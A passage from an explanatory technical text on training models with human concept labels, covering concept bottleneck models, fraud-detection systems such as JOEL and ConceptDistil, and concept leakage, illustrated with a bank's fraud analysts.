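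One of their families shows where the difference comes from. The rule contains a secret string of 0s and 1s, and given the beginning of that string, it adds the next digit. Suppose the string starts with 100 zeros and the rule runs for 100 steps. If it starts from one zero, it ends on the 101st digit; if it starts from two zeros, it ends on the 102nd, and so on. A learner that sees only the last digit of each run needs a separate example for each of these digits, because the digits are unrelated. A learner that sees every step can get digits 101 to 200 from a single example that starts with 100 zeros.

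A learner may not need to see every step. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a related kind of computation, in which each step depends only on the current state and the next input. They prove that for long chains, a learner that chooses which intermediate states to ask about needs far fewer labels than there are steps.

These theorems guarantee little for a single concept such as "unusual behaviour", because the saving comes from using one fixed rule many times, once for every step. The bank has two different rules, one to get from the table to the concept and another to get from the concept to the verdict. The formula from Altabaa and colleagues fits this case better, but to use it the bank would have to know how often bad candidates get the concept wrong.

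### Comments that exist only in training

A teacher's remarks can also help when the model has them only during training. Vapnik proposed this approach in the afterword to a book, and Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed it as "learning using privileged information". Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of a program that must recognise cancer in biopsy images during surgery, when there is no time to consult a pathologist. For past images, the hospital also has the pathologist's written reports. The program can use these reports in training, but during surgery it has only the image.

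Vapnik and Izmailov explain the possible gain by comparing two situations. If some formula of the chosen type classifies every training case correctly, the bound on the learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of examples. If no formula does, the part of the bound that depends on *m* shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*m*. A reduction that takes about 320 examples in the first situation takes 100,000 in the second.

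They attribute the difference to the exceptions. In the second situation, the learner also has to estimate a "slack" for every example, which measures how far the formula may miss it. If a teacher could supply the correct slacks, the learner would regain the faster rate. No teacher knows them, but comments can help the learner estimate them. For example, if an analyst notes that an odd-looking payment came from a customer on holiday, the learner can treat it as an exception instead of changing the formula to fit it.

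Comments on a past case can be useful even if they mention things that nobody will record for future cases, such as a patient's pallor, because they can stop the model from learning the wrong lesson from that case.

Not every comment helps. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learnining with Privileged Information*, prove that learning can be much faster if the privileged information meets certain conditions. According to Vapnik and Izmailov, choosing a suitable language for the comments is the skill that separates good teachers from poor ones. The comments may also be replaceable. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, found that with a large amount of extra data for tuning, a program could learn how much weight to give each training example and outperform the original method without any comments. The idea is still in use, and *Off-Context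 GRPO* (2026) describes training language models on hard problems using hints or the opening part of a reference solution.

### When the marks are wrong or inconsistent

Most of the guarantees above assume that a single formula among the candidates produced all the marks. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the marks never increase the number of examples needed. But if no candidate can reproduce the marks, using them can make the results worse. In Altabaa and colleagues' example, some candidate gets every verdict right, but every candidate gets the concept wrong in every case. A learner that counts a case as correct only if both the verdict and the concept match then scores all the candidates equally badly, and may pick one with terrible verdicts when it would have done better to ignore the marks. Something similar could happen at a bank whose analysts base their marks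 on phone calls that the table doesn't record.

Inconsistent marks also undermine the method of elimination. If an analyst sometimes marks the same payment differently, as the dermoscopists did with moles, one disagreement with her marks no longer proves a candidate wrong. The learner has to compare error rates instead. In the worst case, it learns at the slow rate and needs 100,000 examples to reach the accuracy that 320 would give at the fast rate.

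Even perfectly consistent analysts can make learning harder if they differ from each other. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives intermediate steps from two sources, which always reach the correct answer but by different steps. The learner could easily learn from either source alone. Yet the paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can learn every task of this kind from both, even if each example is labeled with its source.

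The problem arises when each source covers different cases. The learner can train a model on each source's examples, but each model is reliable only on the kind of case its source handled, and the learner may be unable to tell which kind a new case is. If the bank assigns payments to analysts by a simple rule, such as the country of the card, the learner can work out the rule and this difficulty disappears. The difficulty may remain if analysts pick the cases that interest them.

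Joshi and colleagues also prove that a learner can succeed with a small set of steps from one source where a huge unsorted mixture would not be enough. A bank might therefore gain more from a few hundred payments marked by one analyst than from many thousands marked by the whole department. If the learner can instead choose which cases to send to which source, the number it has to send to each doesn't depend on how accurate the final model must be. Both results assume that the sources never disagree about the verdict, but a bank's analysts sometimes will.

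## Training a model on concepts that people have labelled

Once an analyst has labelled 2,000 payments for "unusual behaviour", the bank must decide where in the model to use those labels. It can train a separate model and add its output to the input data as a column, fix the value of one unit inside a neural network, or make every prediction pass through the concept. The choice determines what the outcome predictor, the part of the model that computes the verdict, learns from. It also determines whether correcting a wrong concept value will improve the verdict.

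### Adding the concept as a column

For the bank, the separate classifier that Dix and colleagues suggest would involve these steps:

1. Train a concept predictor on the 2,000 marked payments, using the columns as input and the analyst's mark as the target.
2. Run it on all the bank's payments, so that each gets a number for "unusual behaviour", such as 0.8.
3. Add that number to the table as a new column.
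4. Train the outcome predictor on the old columns and the new one together.

This works with any kind of learner, including decision trees. The first step doesn't use the fraud labels, so they can't distort the concept.

In the second step, the outcome predictor may learn to rely too much on the concept predictor's scores. The concept predictor was trained on the marked payments, so its scores for them will be more accurate than its scores for new payments. A common remedy is to split the marked payments into five parts and score each part with a concept predictor trained on the other four.

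A more basic limitation is that the outcome predictor still receives the original columns directly. Suppose the model blocks the £890 payment in Lisbon, and the analyst, who knows that the customer is on holiday, changes "unusual behaviour" from 0.8 to 0. The amount, the hour and the place haven't changed, and the outcome predictor may treat them as signs of fraud in their own right, so the correction might have very little effect.

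### Clamping a unit

Dix and colleagues' other proposal puts the concept inside a neural network. They pick an arbitrary unit in a narrow layer, where they expect the network to encode higher-level concepts, and assign it to "unusual behaviour". Payments without a mark train the network as usual. If the analyst has marked a payment as unusual, a training step goes like this:

1. The network computes the unit's value from the columns. Say it gets 0.3.
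2. The program stores the 0.3 and passes the analyst's value, 1, to the next layer.
3. The layers above compute the outcome from that 1, and training corrects them by comparing the result with the fraud label.
4. At the clamped unit, the program takes the gap between the two values, 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and uses it to correct the layers below, as if the unit were an output of the network.

Passing the 1 forward keeps training from adjusting the last layer to compensate for a mistake in the layers below. Suppose the last layer doubles the unit's value, adds −1 from the other units, and converts the sum into a probability of fraud. With 0.3 the sum is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40, but with 1 the sum is 1 and the probability is 0.73. If the payment was a fraud, clamping makes the error much smaller, so training changes the last layer less.

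Without experiments, it is unclear how well this would work with few marks. If only 2,000 payments out of five million are marked, 2,499 out of every 2,500 corrections to the unit come from the fraud labels alone, which may pull the unit towards anything that helps predict fraud. Dix and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the corrections from clamped cases, but a very large weight would make the network fit the quirks of those 2,000 payments.

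The other units in the layer can also still encode a version of the concept, so correcting the clamped unit could have as little effect as correcting an extra column. When the model is in use, nobody supplies the 1, so if the network still computes 0.3 for such a payment, the layers above receive 0.3.

### Sending everything through the concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, the input features affect the predicted outcome only through the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the prediction as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* predicts concept values from the features *x*, and *f* predicts the outcome from those values. An engineer can convert an ordinary neural network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for wrong concept values.

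Training needs cases with features *x*, concept labels *c* and an outcome label *y*. Let *L*ᵧ measure the error in the outcome and *L*꜀ the error in the concepts, summed over all concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training:

- **Independent:** choose *g* to minimise *L*꜀(*g*(*x*), *c*), and separately choose *f* to minimise *L*ᵧ(*f*(*c*), *y*). The outcome predictor learns from people's concept labels.
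- **Sequential:** train *g* in the same way, then choose *f* to minimise *L*ᵧ(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*). The outcome predictor learns from the predicted concepts, including their errors.
- **Joint:** choose *f* and *g* together to minimise *L*ᵧ(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*L*꜀(*g*(*x*), *c*). The number λ sets how much the concepts matter compared with the outcome. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as it grows very large, the result approaches sequential training.

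The designs differ in what the outcome predictor receives:

| Design | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Extra column | All features and the predicted concept | The same |
| Clamping | The person's value where there is one, otherwise the unit's own; also the other units | The unit's own value and the other units |
| Independent bottleneck | Only the concept labels | Only the predicted concepts |
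| Sequential bottleneck | Only the predictions of a finished concept predictor | The same |
| Joint bottleneck | Only the predictions of a concept predictor that is still changing | Only the finished predictor's predictions |

An example with 1,000 payments shows why the difference between training and use matters. Suppose 100 of the payments are truly unusual and 30 of those are fraud, while the other 900 include 9 frauds. The concept predictor flags 80 of the unusual payments and, by mistake, 90 of the others. If its mistakes are unrelated to fraud, about 25 of the 170 flagged payments are fraud, or 15 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of the truly unusual payments.

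An independently trained outcome predictor has learned that 30 per cent of unusual payments are fraud, so it gives every flagged payment a fraud probability of 0.30, which is twice the correct figure. A sequentially trained predictor correctly gives flagged payments a probability of 0.15, but it still gives 0.15 after an analyst confirms that a payment is unusual, when the correct probability is 0.30. The independent model is therefore better if the bank's analysts check the predicted concepts, and the sequential model is better if they don't.

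### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models on two image tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in a knee from 0 to 3, using 36,369 data points and ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, in grade points.

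| Model | Error in knee grade | Wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. The ordinary network was the most accurate of the four on the bird task. The knee task suits this design unusually well because radiologists use those same concepts to assign the grade, whereas fraud analysts have no agreed list of concepts that determines the verdict.

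Koh and colleagues also analysed when a bottleneck saves data. They assumed that the concepts are noisy weighted sums of *d* normally distributed features, and that the outcome is a noisy weighted sum of *k* concepts. They then compared an independent bottleneck with a model that goes straight from features to outcome. With many training cases, the ratio of their excess errors (the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable) is at most

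((*k*/*d*) × σ²ᵧ + σ²꜀) ÷ (σ²ᵧ + σ²꜀)

Here σ²ᵧ and σ²꜀ are the variances of the noise in the outcome and in the concepts. With 10 concepts and 1,000 features, the ratio is at most 0.11 if the outcome's noise variance is nine times that of the concepts. If the concepts' noise variance is nine times that of the outcome, the bound rises to 0.90, and most of the guaranteed improvement disappears. A bank can therefore expect a bottleneck to help less if its analysts label the concept inconsistently.

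### Correcting a concept

The main attraction of a bottleneck is intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept with the right value and the model recomputes the outcome. On the knee data, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten concepts were correct, the independent model was the most accurate, as the payment example suggests.

A correction can also make the prediction worse. Koh and colleagues trained one joint model on the knees with λ at 0.01, so that the outcome counted far more than the concepts. Its concept values no longer matched the true concepts well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. It is less clear why corrections became less effective when a simple weighted sum replaced the small neural network that computed the knee grade, since the two models were about equally accurate before any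 corrections. A model's accuracy on the concepts and the outcome is therefore not enough to predict whether corrections will help.

In these tests, a program looked up the right values instead of doctors or birdwatchers providing them. Koh and colleagues had also given every bird of a species the same attributes, so all crows were labelled as having black wings if most of them did. A "correction" could therefore be true of the species but not of the individual bird, and for this reason they call the bird results optimistic.

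### Bottleneck models since 2020

Research on these models has grown quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Over 80 per cent used only images. Only seven of the models in its catalogue were tested on tables, including Lage and Doshi-Velez's method of building concepts from lists of features. Many recent models take their concept labels from vision and language models instead of people.

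The accuracy lost on the birds is still a problem. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that bottleneck models remain less accurate than opaque ones, and that some recent models bypass the bottleneck entirely. Knab and colleagues trace the loss to the design's assumption that, once the concepts are known, the features add no information about the outcome. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the model either loses the missing information or carries it in the concept values (leakage). Some newer models add a direct route from the features to the outcome to recover the accuracy, but then a correction has the same weakness as it does with an extra column.

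No training method has become standard. Knab and colleagues found that joint and sequential training are widely used, and note that independent training makes corrections more effective but may require concept labels for training both parts. Newer correction methods select which concepts a person should check, adjust related concepts after one correction, or store a correction and reapply it to similar cases. Systematic tests with real users are still scarce.

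They also point out that a zero can mean weak evidence for a concept, evidence against it, or no information. A bank's labels would be ambiguous in the same way. An analyst who leaves "unusual behaviour" unticked may have decided that it doesn't apply, or may have stopped looking after finding a false address.

### JOEL, a bottleneck for fraud analysts

The fraud system from Balayan and colleagues comes much closer to the bank's problem than knees or birds. They work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-prevention software, and they call their model JOEL. It is a joint bottleneck: a neural network with five hidden layers feeds a layer of concepts, and that layer feeds the fraud decision. Training minimises the sum of two losses, one for the fraud decision and one for the concepts:

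*L* = *L*(decision) + *L*(concepts)

Both losses are cross-entropies, which grow as the model gives less probability to the right answer. They have equal weight, so λ is 1 in Koh and colleagues' notation. Training on the decision loss also changes the layers below the concepts, so the fraud labels affect what each concept unit responds to.

The data came from an online retailer and covered 9.3 million payments, about 2 per cent of them fraudulent. The payments had no concept labels, but the retailer already had a system of fraud rules. Balayan and colleagues made about 300 links between the rules and concepts, and fraud specialists checked them. For example, they linked the rule "User tried *n* different cards last week" to both "Suspicious Customer" and "Suspicious Payment". Whenever the rule fired, a program gave the payment both labels.

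Balayan and colleagues trained 71 versions of JOEL and 71 versions of a network that predicts the concepts and the decision side by side. The version of JOEL they chose, the best at detecting fraud, caught 22.8 per cent of frauds while wrongly flagging 3 per cent of legitimate payments. Among 10,000 payments with 150 frauds, it would catch about 34 frauds and wrongly flag about 296 legitimate payments. The best side-by-side network caught 20.0 per cent of frauds, though some of these networks predicted the concepts better.

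Three of the company's fraud experts then reviewed 1,561 payments, selecting the concepts they noticed in each and deciding whether it was fraudulent. In a preliminary check, their accuracy ranged from 60 to 64 per cent. Balayan and colleagues continued training JOEL on 1,000 of the expert-labelled payments, a step they call human teaching, and kept the other 561 for testing.

The table gives the AUC for each concept. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random payment with the concept higher than a random payment without it, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

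| Concept | Rule labels | Expert labels, before teaching | Expert labels, after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious Items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious billing shipping | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Suspicious Delivery | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Suspicious Email | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious Payment | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious Device | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
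| High speed ordering | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious Customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| All details match | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Balayan and colleagues report that teaching improved the concepts by 13.57 per cent, a relative gain from a mean AUC of 0.539 to 0.613. But the twelve values in the table average 0.533 before teaching and 0.597 after it, a gain of about 12 per cent.

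More than half of that net gain comes from "Suspicious Items", and this part may be less impressive than it looks. An AUC of 0.29 means the model tended to rank the payments in the wrong order before teaching. Reversing its scores would have given 0.71, the same AUC it reached after teaching.

The model got worse at predicting four concepts: "High speed ordering", "Suspicious Customer", "Nothing suspicious" and "Good customer history". Balayan and colleagues suspect that the experts understood these concepts differently, and suggest using only labels on which several experts agree. Some of the smaller changes may be noise. If a concept applies to one payment in nine, only about 62 of the 561 test payments have it, and chance can easily move the AUC by 0.04. But the AUC for "Suspicious Customer" was already below 0.5 and fell by 0.10, so the model clearly did not learn what the experts meant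 by it from the 1,000 payments they labelled.

### A definition through the back door

The model scores much better with the rule labels, but those labels don't test whether it learned an undefined concept. A program that assigns "Suspicious Customer" whenever at least one of certain rules applies gives the concept a definition, much like Lage and Doshi-Velez's lists, in which one matching feature is enough. The AUC of 0.94 shows that a neural network can reproduce the retailer's rules. Only the experts' labels test whether it learned the analysts' concept, and on those it did slightly worse than guessing.

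The labels may not explain the whole gap between 0.94 and 0.46, because the experts may also have reviewed a different mix of payments. In a follow-up by the same group, 37 per cent of the expert-labelled payments were fraudulent, compared with about 2 per cent of the training data. Concepts are probably harder to tell apart when most of the payments look suspicious.

That follow-up, *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021), measured the overlap between the two kinds of label with the Jaccard index. The index is the number of labels that both sources gave, divided by the number that at least one of them gave. If the rules assign two concepts to a payment, and the expert assigns one of those and a different one, the index is one third. The overlap was low, which the paper gives as evidence that the rule labels are noisy.

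They trained some bottleneck models on 842 expert-labelled payments and others on about 4.8 million rule-labelled ones, then tested both on the experts' labels. The models trained on the expert labels learned the concepts better, but the expert set was far too small for detecting fraud. The best model trained on it caught only about 15 per cent of frauds while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of legitimate payments, whereas most models trained on the rule labels caught more than half of frauds.

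The best compromise was to train the model on the rule labels first and then on the expert labels. Belém and colleagues proposed freezing the hidden layers after the first stage, so that the expert labels would change only the layers that compute the concepts and the decision. Compared with training on expert labels alone, the best model caught about five times as many frauds and scored 9 per cent higher on the concepts. For a bank with old rules and little expert time, using the rules for a first stage of training seems better than treating them as the truth.

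### Moving the concepts out of the decision

The same group later used experts' marks to produce the large set of labels. In *ConceptDistil*, Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) collected concept labels for 2,643 payments and used 1,934 of them to train "Concept Teachers", random forests that estimate the concepts. The teachers then labelled hundreds of thousands of other payments, and a neural network learned from those. On 506 expert-labelled test payments, the teachers had a mean AUC of 0.757 and the network 0.781.

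The teachers also received information that isn't available when a payment arrives, such as which rules had fired and what analysts had decided. This resembles Vapnik's use of a pathologist's reports in training. But a teacher given an analyst's decision to decline a payment may label the payment suspicious for that reason alone, and the concept label would then encode the analyst's decision.

These AUCs are much higher than JOEL's, but they cover a shorter list of six concepts. The list omits three of the concepts on which JOEL was weak: "Suspicious Customer", "Nothing suspicious" and "All details match".

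Bento and colleagues also found that a bottleneck made fraud detection worse. When each model wrongly flagged 5 per cent of legitimate payments, the bottleneck model caught 60.6 per cent of frauds, an ordinary neural network caught 65.6 per cent, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, caught 68.3 per cent. If 2 per cent of the million test payments were fraudulent, the bottleneck model would have missed about 1,500 more frauds than LightGBM.

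The concepts help to explain the loss, because some of them are only weakly linked to fraud. Experts marked "High speed ordering" on 20 per cent of the fraudulent payments they reviewed and 8 per cent of the legitimate ones. About a quarter of the reviewed payments were fraudulent, so only about 44 per cent of the payments marked "High speed ordering" were fraud. The difference was smaller for "Suspicious Items", which experts marked on 22 per cent of fraudulent payments and 17 per cent of legitimate ones. A model that predicted all six concepts perfectly might still lack much of the information needed to detect fraud.

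Bento and colleagues therefore left the decision to the more accurate model and trained a second model to explain it. The second model predicts the concepts and then approximates the first model's score as a weighted sum of them, with weights that depend on the payment. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimates differed from LightGBM's scores by 0.086 on average and from the neural network's by 0.029. Decisions lose no accuracy under this approach, but an analyst can no longer improve them by correcting a concept, because the model that makes them doesn't use the concepts.

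*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) kept this division and added links between the concepts. In one example, the absence of "Good Customer History" makes several suspicious concepts more likely. With these links, the explanation can include an estimate of how the fraud score would change if a concept were present or absent.

In their tests, a joint bottleneck model caught 47.5 per cent of frauds, compared with 63.4 per cent for an ordinary network. The bottleneck may account for only part of this gap, because the bottleneck model apparently trained only on a sample of the most uncertain payments, while the ordinary network trained on the full data.

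Two other results in the paper are weaker than they look. The explainer assigned about 82 per cent of the concept labels correctly, but a model that always answered "no" would do about as well if the concepts were as common as in Bento and colleagues' expert labels. The version of the explainer that best reproduced the neural network's scores had an average error of 0.007, but it receives the score itself as one of its inputs. Without that input, the average error was 0.034, slightly lower than the 0.038 of a bottleneck model trained to imitate the same scores.

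All of these results come from stored payments. Balayan (2022) explains in a master's thesis on JOEL, *Human-Interpretable Explanations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, that the intended users were analysts who review flagged payments in Feedzai's case-management software. The thesis also reports validation on a dataset, and none of the group's later papers describes analysts using these models in their daily work.

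## Whether a predicted concept carries only its own meaning

Suppose a bank trains a bottleneck model on its analysts' marks. For payments that an analyst would call unusual, the model gives "unusual behaviour" a value of 0.81 if the payment is foreign and 0.89 if it is domestic. Both values mean "yes", but the outcome predictor, which doesn't receive the country, can infer from the value whether the payment is foreign. This is called leakage, where a predicted concept's value contains information beyond the concept and the outcome predictor uses it.

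Suppose half of the unusual payments are foreign, and 40 per cent of the foreign ones are fraud, compared with 10 per cent of the domestic ones. A predictor given only the fact that a payment is unusual can do no better than a fraud probability of 0.25. If the value for "unusual behaviour" is 0.81 for the foreign payments and 0.89 for the domestic ones, the predictor can use that difference to output 0.40 and 0.10 instead. An analyst would then see the payment with the lower value get the higher fraud probability, for no visible reason. If she correctly confirms that the foreign payment is unusual by setting the value to 1, the model may treat the 1 like the 0.89 of a domestic payment and lower the fraud probability to 0.10, which makes the prediction worse.

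### Why training encourages it

Joint training, which minimises concept errors and outcome errors together, rewards this code. With cross-entropy, the concept loss for a payment marked as unusual is −ln(*v*), where *v* is the predicted value. If the model gave all these payments 0.85, their average concept loss would be 0.1625. Splitting them into 0.81 and 0.89 raises it to 0.1636 but lowers the outcome loss from 0.562 to 0.499. The code therefore adds about 0.001 to the concept loss and takes about 0.063 off the outcome loss, which reduces the total unless the bank gives the concept loss more than fifty times the weight of the outcome loss.

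Encoding the country in another concept's value helps the outcome predictor only because the list of concepts is incomplete. If "foreign" were a concept with its own unit, the predictor could get the country from that unit, and encoding it elsewhere would not help. Lists of fraud concepts seem to be incomplete, since Bento and colleagues' bottleneck with six concepts caught clearly fewer frauds than models without a bottleneck.

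Soft values, which are numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no, can encode extra information. They can leak this information even if the concept predictor was trained without fraud labels. The predictor's confidence depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it also reflects other properties of the case. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes this as a projection of the data onto fewer dimensions, which preserves some of the data's structure. For example, foreign payments might get slightly lower values by accident, and an outcome predictor trained on those values could use the difference.

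### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues, but gave each model only one of the ten concepts. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grade points, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with one concept had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. The single value these models predicted must therefore have carried much more information about the grade than the true concept value did. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those from the true values.

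Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that separate training doesn't always keep other information out of a predicted concept. They trained a concept predictor on "is a four" and "is a five", using a set of handwritten digits that contained no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted values. The correct answer to both concepts was "no" for every image, so the true concepts were useless for this task, but the network was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictor's confidence in each "no" evidently carried information about the digit. The value for "is a four" closely followed the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone was enough to classify 86 per cent of them correctly.

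In their other experiment, the outcome was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated concepts applied, but the model received labels for only two. When those two agree, they determine the outcome, and when they disagree, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so predicting from those two alone gives an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't consistently learn that concept and sometimes picked up the other two.

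A year later, *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) clarified the effect on corrections by comparing models that pass on soft values with "hard" models, which pass on only yes or no. For one test, which used Koh and colleagues' bird data, the table shows how often each model got all of a bird's attributes right and how often it got the species right.

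| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each attribute predicted in light of earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the concepts hardly counted in training. The model got all 112 attributes right in only 0.1 per cent of cases, but it was among the best at naming the species. A single wrong attribute is enough to fail this test, so most of its attributes may still have been right. The high score in the last row also calls for some caution, because a model could recognise the species first and then output the attributes that all birds of that species share in the data.

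Havasi and colleagues corrected the predicted concepts on birds and on a task of scoring how ill hospital patients were. The corrections quickly made the sequential and joint soft models worse. These models still made mistakes when every concept was supplied, because the corrections had erased the information that the outcome predictor relied on. The hard models and the independent soft model improved.

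### Putting a number on leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage as the information that the predicted concepts *ĉ* give about the outcome *y* once the true concepts *c* are known:

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome. For the bank's unusual payments, it is 0.562 if we know only that they are unusual, and 0.499 if we also know whether the model's value was 0.81 or 0.89. The leakage is the difference, 0.063, which is also what the code saved in training.

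Nobody knows these uncertainties for real data, so Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to predict the outcome, one from the true concepts and one from the true and predicted concepts together. The difference between their losses estimates the leakage. On artificial data with 30 planted levels of leakage, the estimate generally fell as the planted leakage did. It was steadiest with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Some estimates were below zero, though true leakage can't be negative, so a bank with 2,000 marked payments shouldn't conclude much from a small estimate.

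Another measure is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the outcome than its true value does. In its simplest form this is *I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*), which equals the information the prediction adds minus the information it loses through mistakes. A poor concept predictor can therefore leak a lot and still score zero. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.108 for a version that represents its uncertainty about each concept, and 0.0017 for an energy-based version. The energy-based version predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts leak almost nothing but also don't explain the prediction.

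### Keeping the extra information out

The simplest remedy is to round each predicted concept to 0 or 1, so that 0.81 and 0.89 both become 1. Rounding usually lowers accuracy, and the rounded concepts can still carry extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, can together capture a good deal about each case.

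Havasi and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy with two additions to hard models. The first is a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no units that learn whatever the named concepts leave out. When a decision has to rest on the named concepts alone, the model can average over the possible values of these units. The second addition, which produced the last row of the table, has the model predict the concepts one after another, so it can learn that an animal with fur won't have scales. On the hospital data, this made each pass through the training data take about six times as long.

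The side channel also gives a way to estimate how complete a list of concepts is:

completeness = *I*(*y*; *c*) ÷ *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*)

Here *x* stands for the input features. The score is 1 if the features add nothing to the concepts, and a low score is a sign that the bank's list lacks something. On the birds, the score reached 1 before the list was long enough for the best accuracy with true concepts. Some attributes help to identify the bird but aren't in the image, such as the colour of a belly that the photograph doesn't show. Someone has to supply these attributes, as with the patient's pallor.

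Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega propose a different remedy in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). In an ordinary bottleneck, the model must predict the concept from the unit's value. They also require the value to be predictable from the concept. Someone who knows only that a payment is unusual can't predict whether the value is 0.81 or 0.89, so training pushes these two values together.

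### Responding to the wrong part of the input

A concept predictor can also give the right answer based on the wrong features. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines each concept's local region as the smallest set of features that fully determines the concept. For "has a red tail", that would be the pixels of the tail. A predictor respects locality if changes outside this region don't change its prediction. This differs from leakage, which concerns what the outcome predictor can infer from a concept's predicted value.

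Their strictest test searches for the most damaging change outside the region:

the largest |*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)| over all *x*′ that match *x* inside the region

Raman and colleagues ran the search on simple pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so one shape carried no information about another. The networks identified every shape correctly. Yet in the deepest networks, which had seven layers, the search found changes elsewhere in the picture that moved a concept's value by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search may produce pictures that would never occur in practice, however. When they instead covered up another shape, the value for a seven-layer network moved by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.50 when they covered the shape the concept describes.

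The bird results are more worrying because they needed no such search. Covering the relevant part of the bird changed the concept's value by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model could still predict the colour of a hidden tail, apparently by inferring it from the head and body. Margeloiu and colleagues had already noticed that heat maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, though they doubted whether such maps suit these models. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made predictions more consistent among cases with the same true value. Neither stopping training early, nor penalising large weights, nor training on deliberately altered images removed the sensitivity found by the strictest test without reducing accuracy.

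A bank could use this approach for "Suspicious Email", which should depend on the columns about the email address. "Unusual behaviour" isn't tied to particular columns, so its local region is the whole input. Raman and colleagues note that every predictor passes the test for such a concept, because there is nothing outside the region to change. The bank could still ask its analysts which columns should never matter, such as the order in which payments entered the database, and check that changing them doesn't affect the predicted concept. This would catch some faults without requiring a definition.

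### The case for allowing some leakage

Most researchers regard leakage as a defect. Havasi and colleagues argue that with leakage, a supervisor can never be sure whether a high value means the concept is present or encodes something else, and that corrections become unreliable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that people can rarely list every concept that matters. If the list is incomplete, a model without leakage has to discard useful information, and few people will use a model that is much less accurate.

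The proposal controls the extra information by keeping it apart from the concepts. Leakage is "benign" if the representation meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the residual part *R* holds whatever the features *X* reveal about the outcome *Y* beyond the concepts *C*, or *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). Localisation means that what each concept contributes to the outcome is in the part of the representation that a correction changes. At the bank, "foreign" would go into a separate unit, and "unusual behaviour" would be 0.85 for both kinds of payment. An analyst could then set "unusual behaviour" to 1 without erasing the information about the country.

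To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to joint training:

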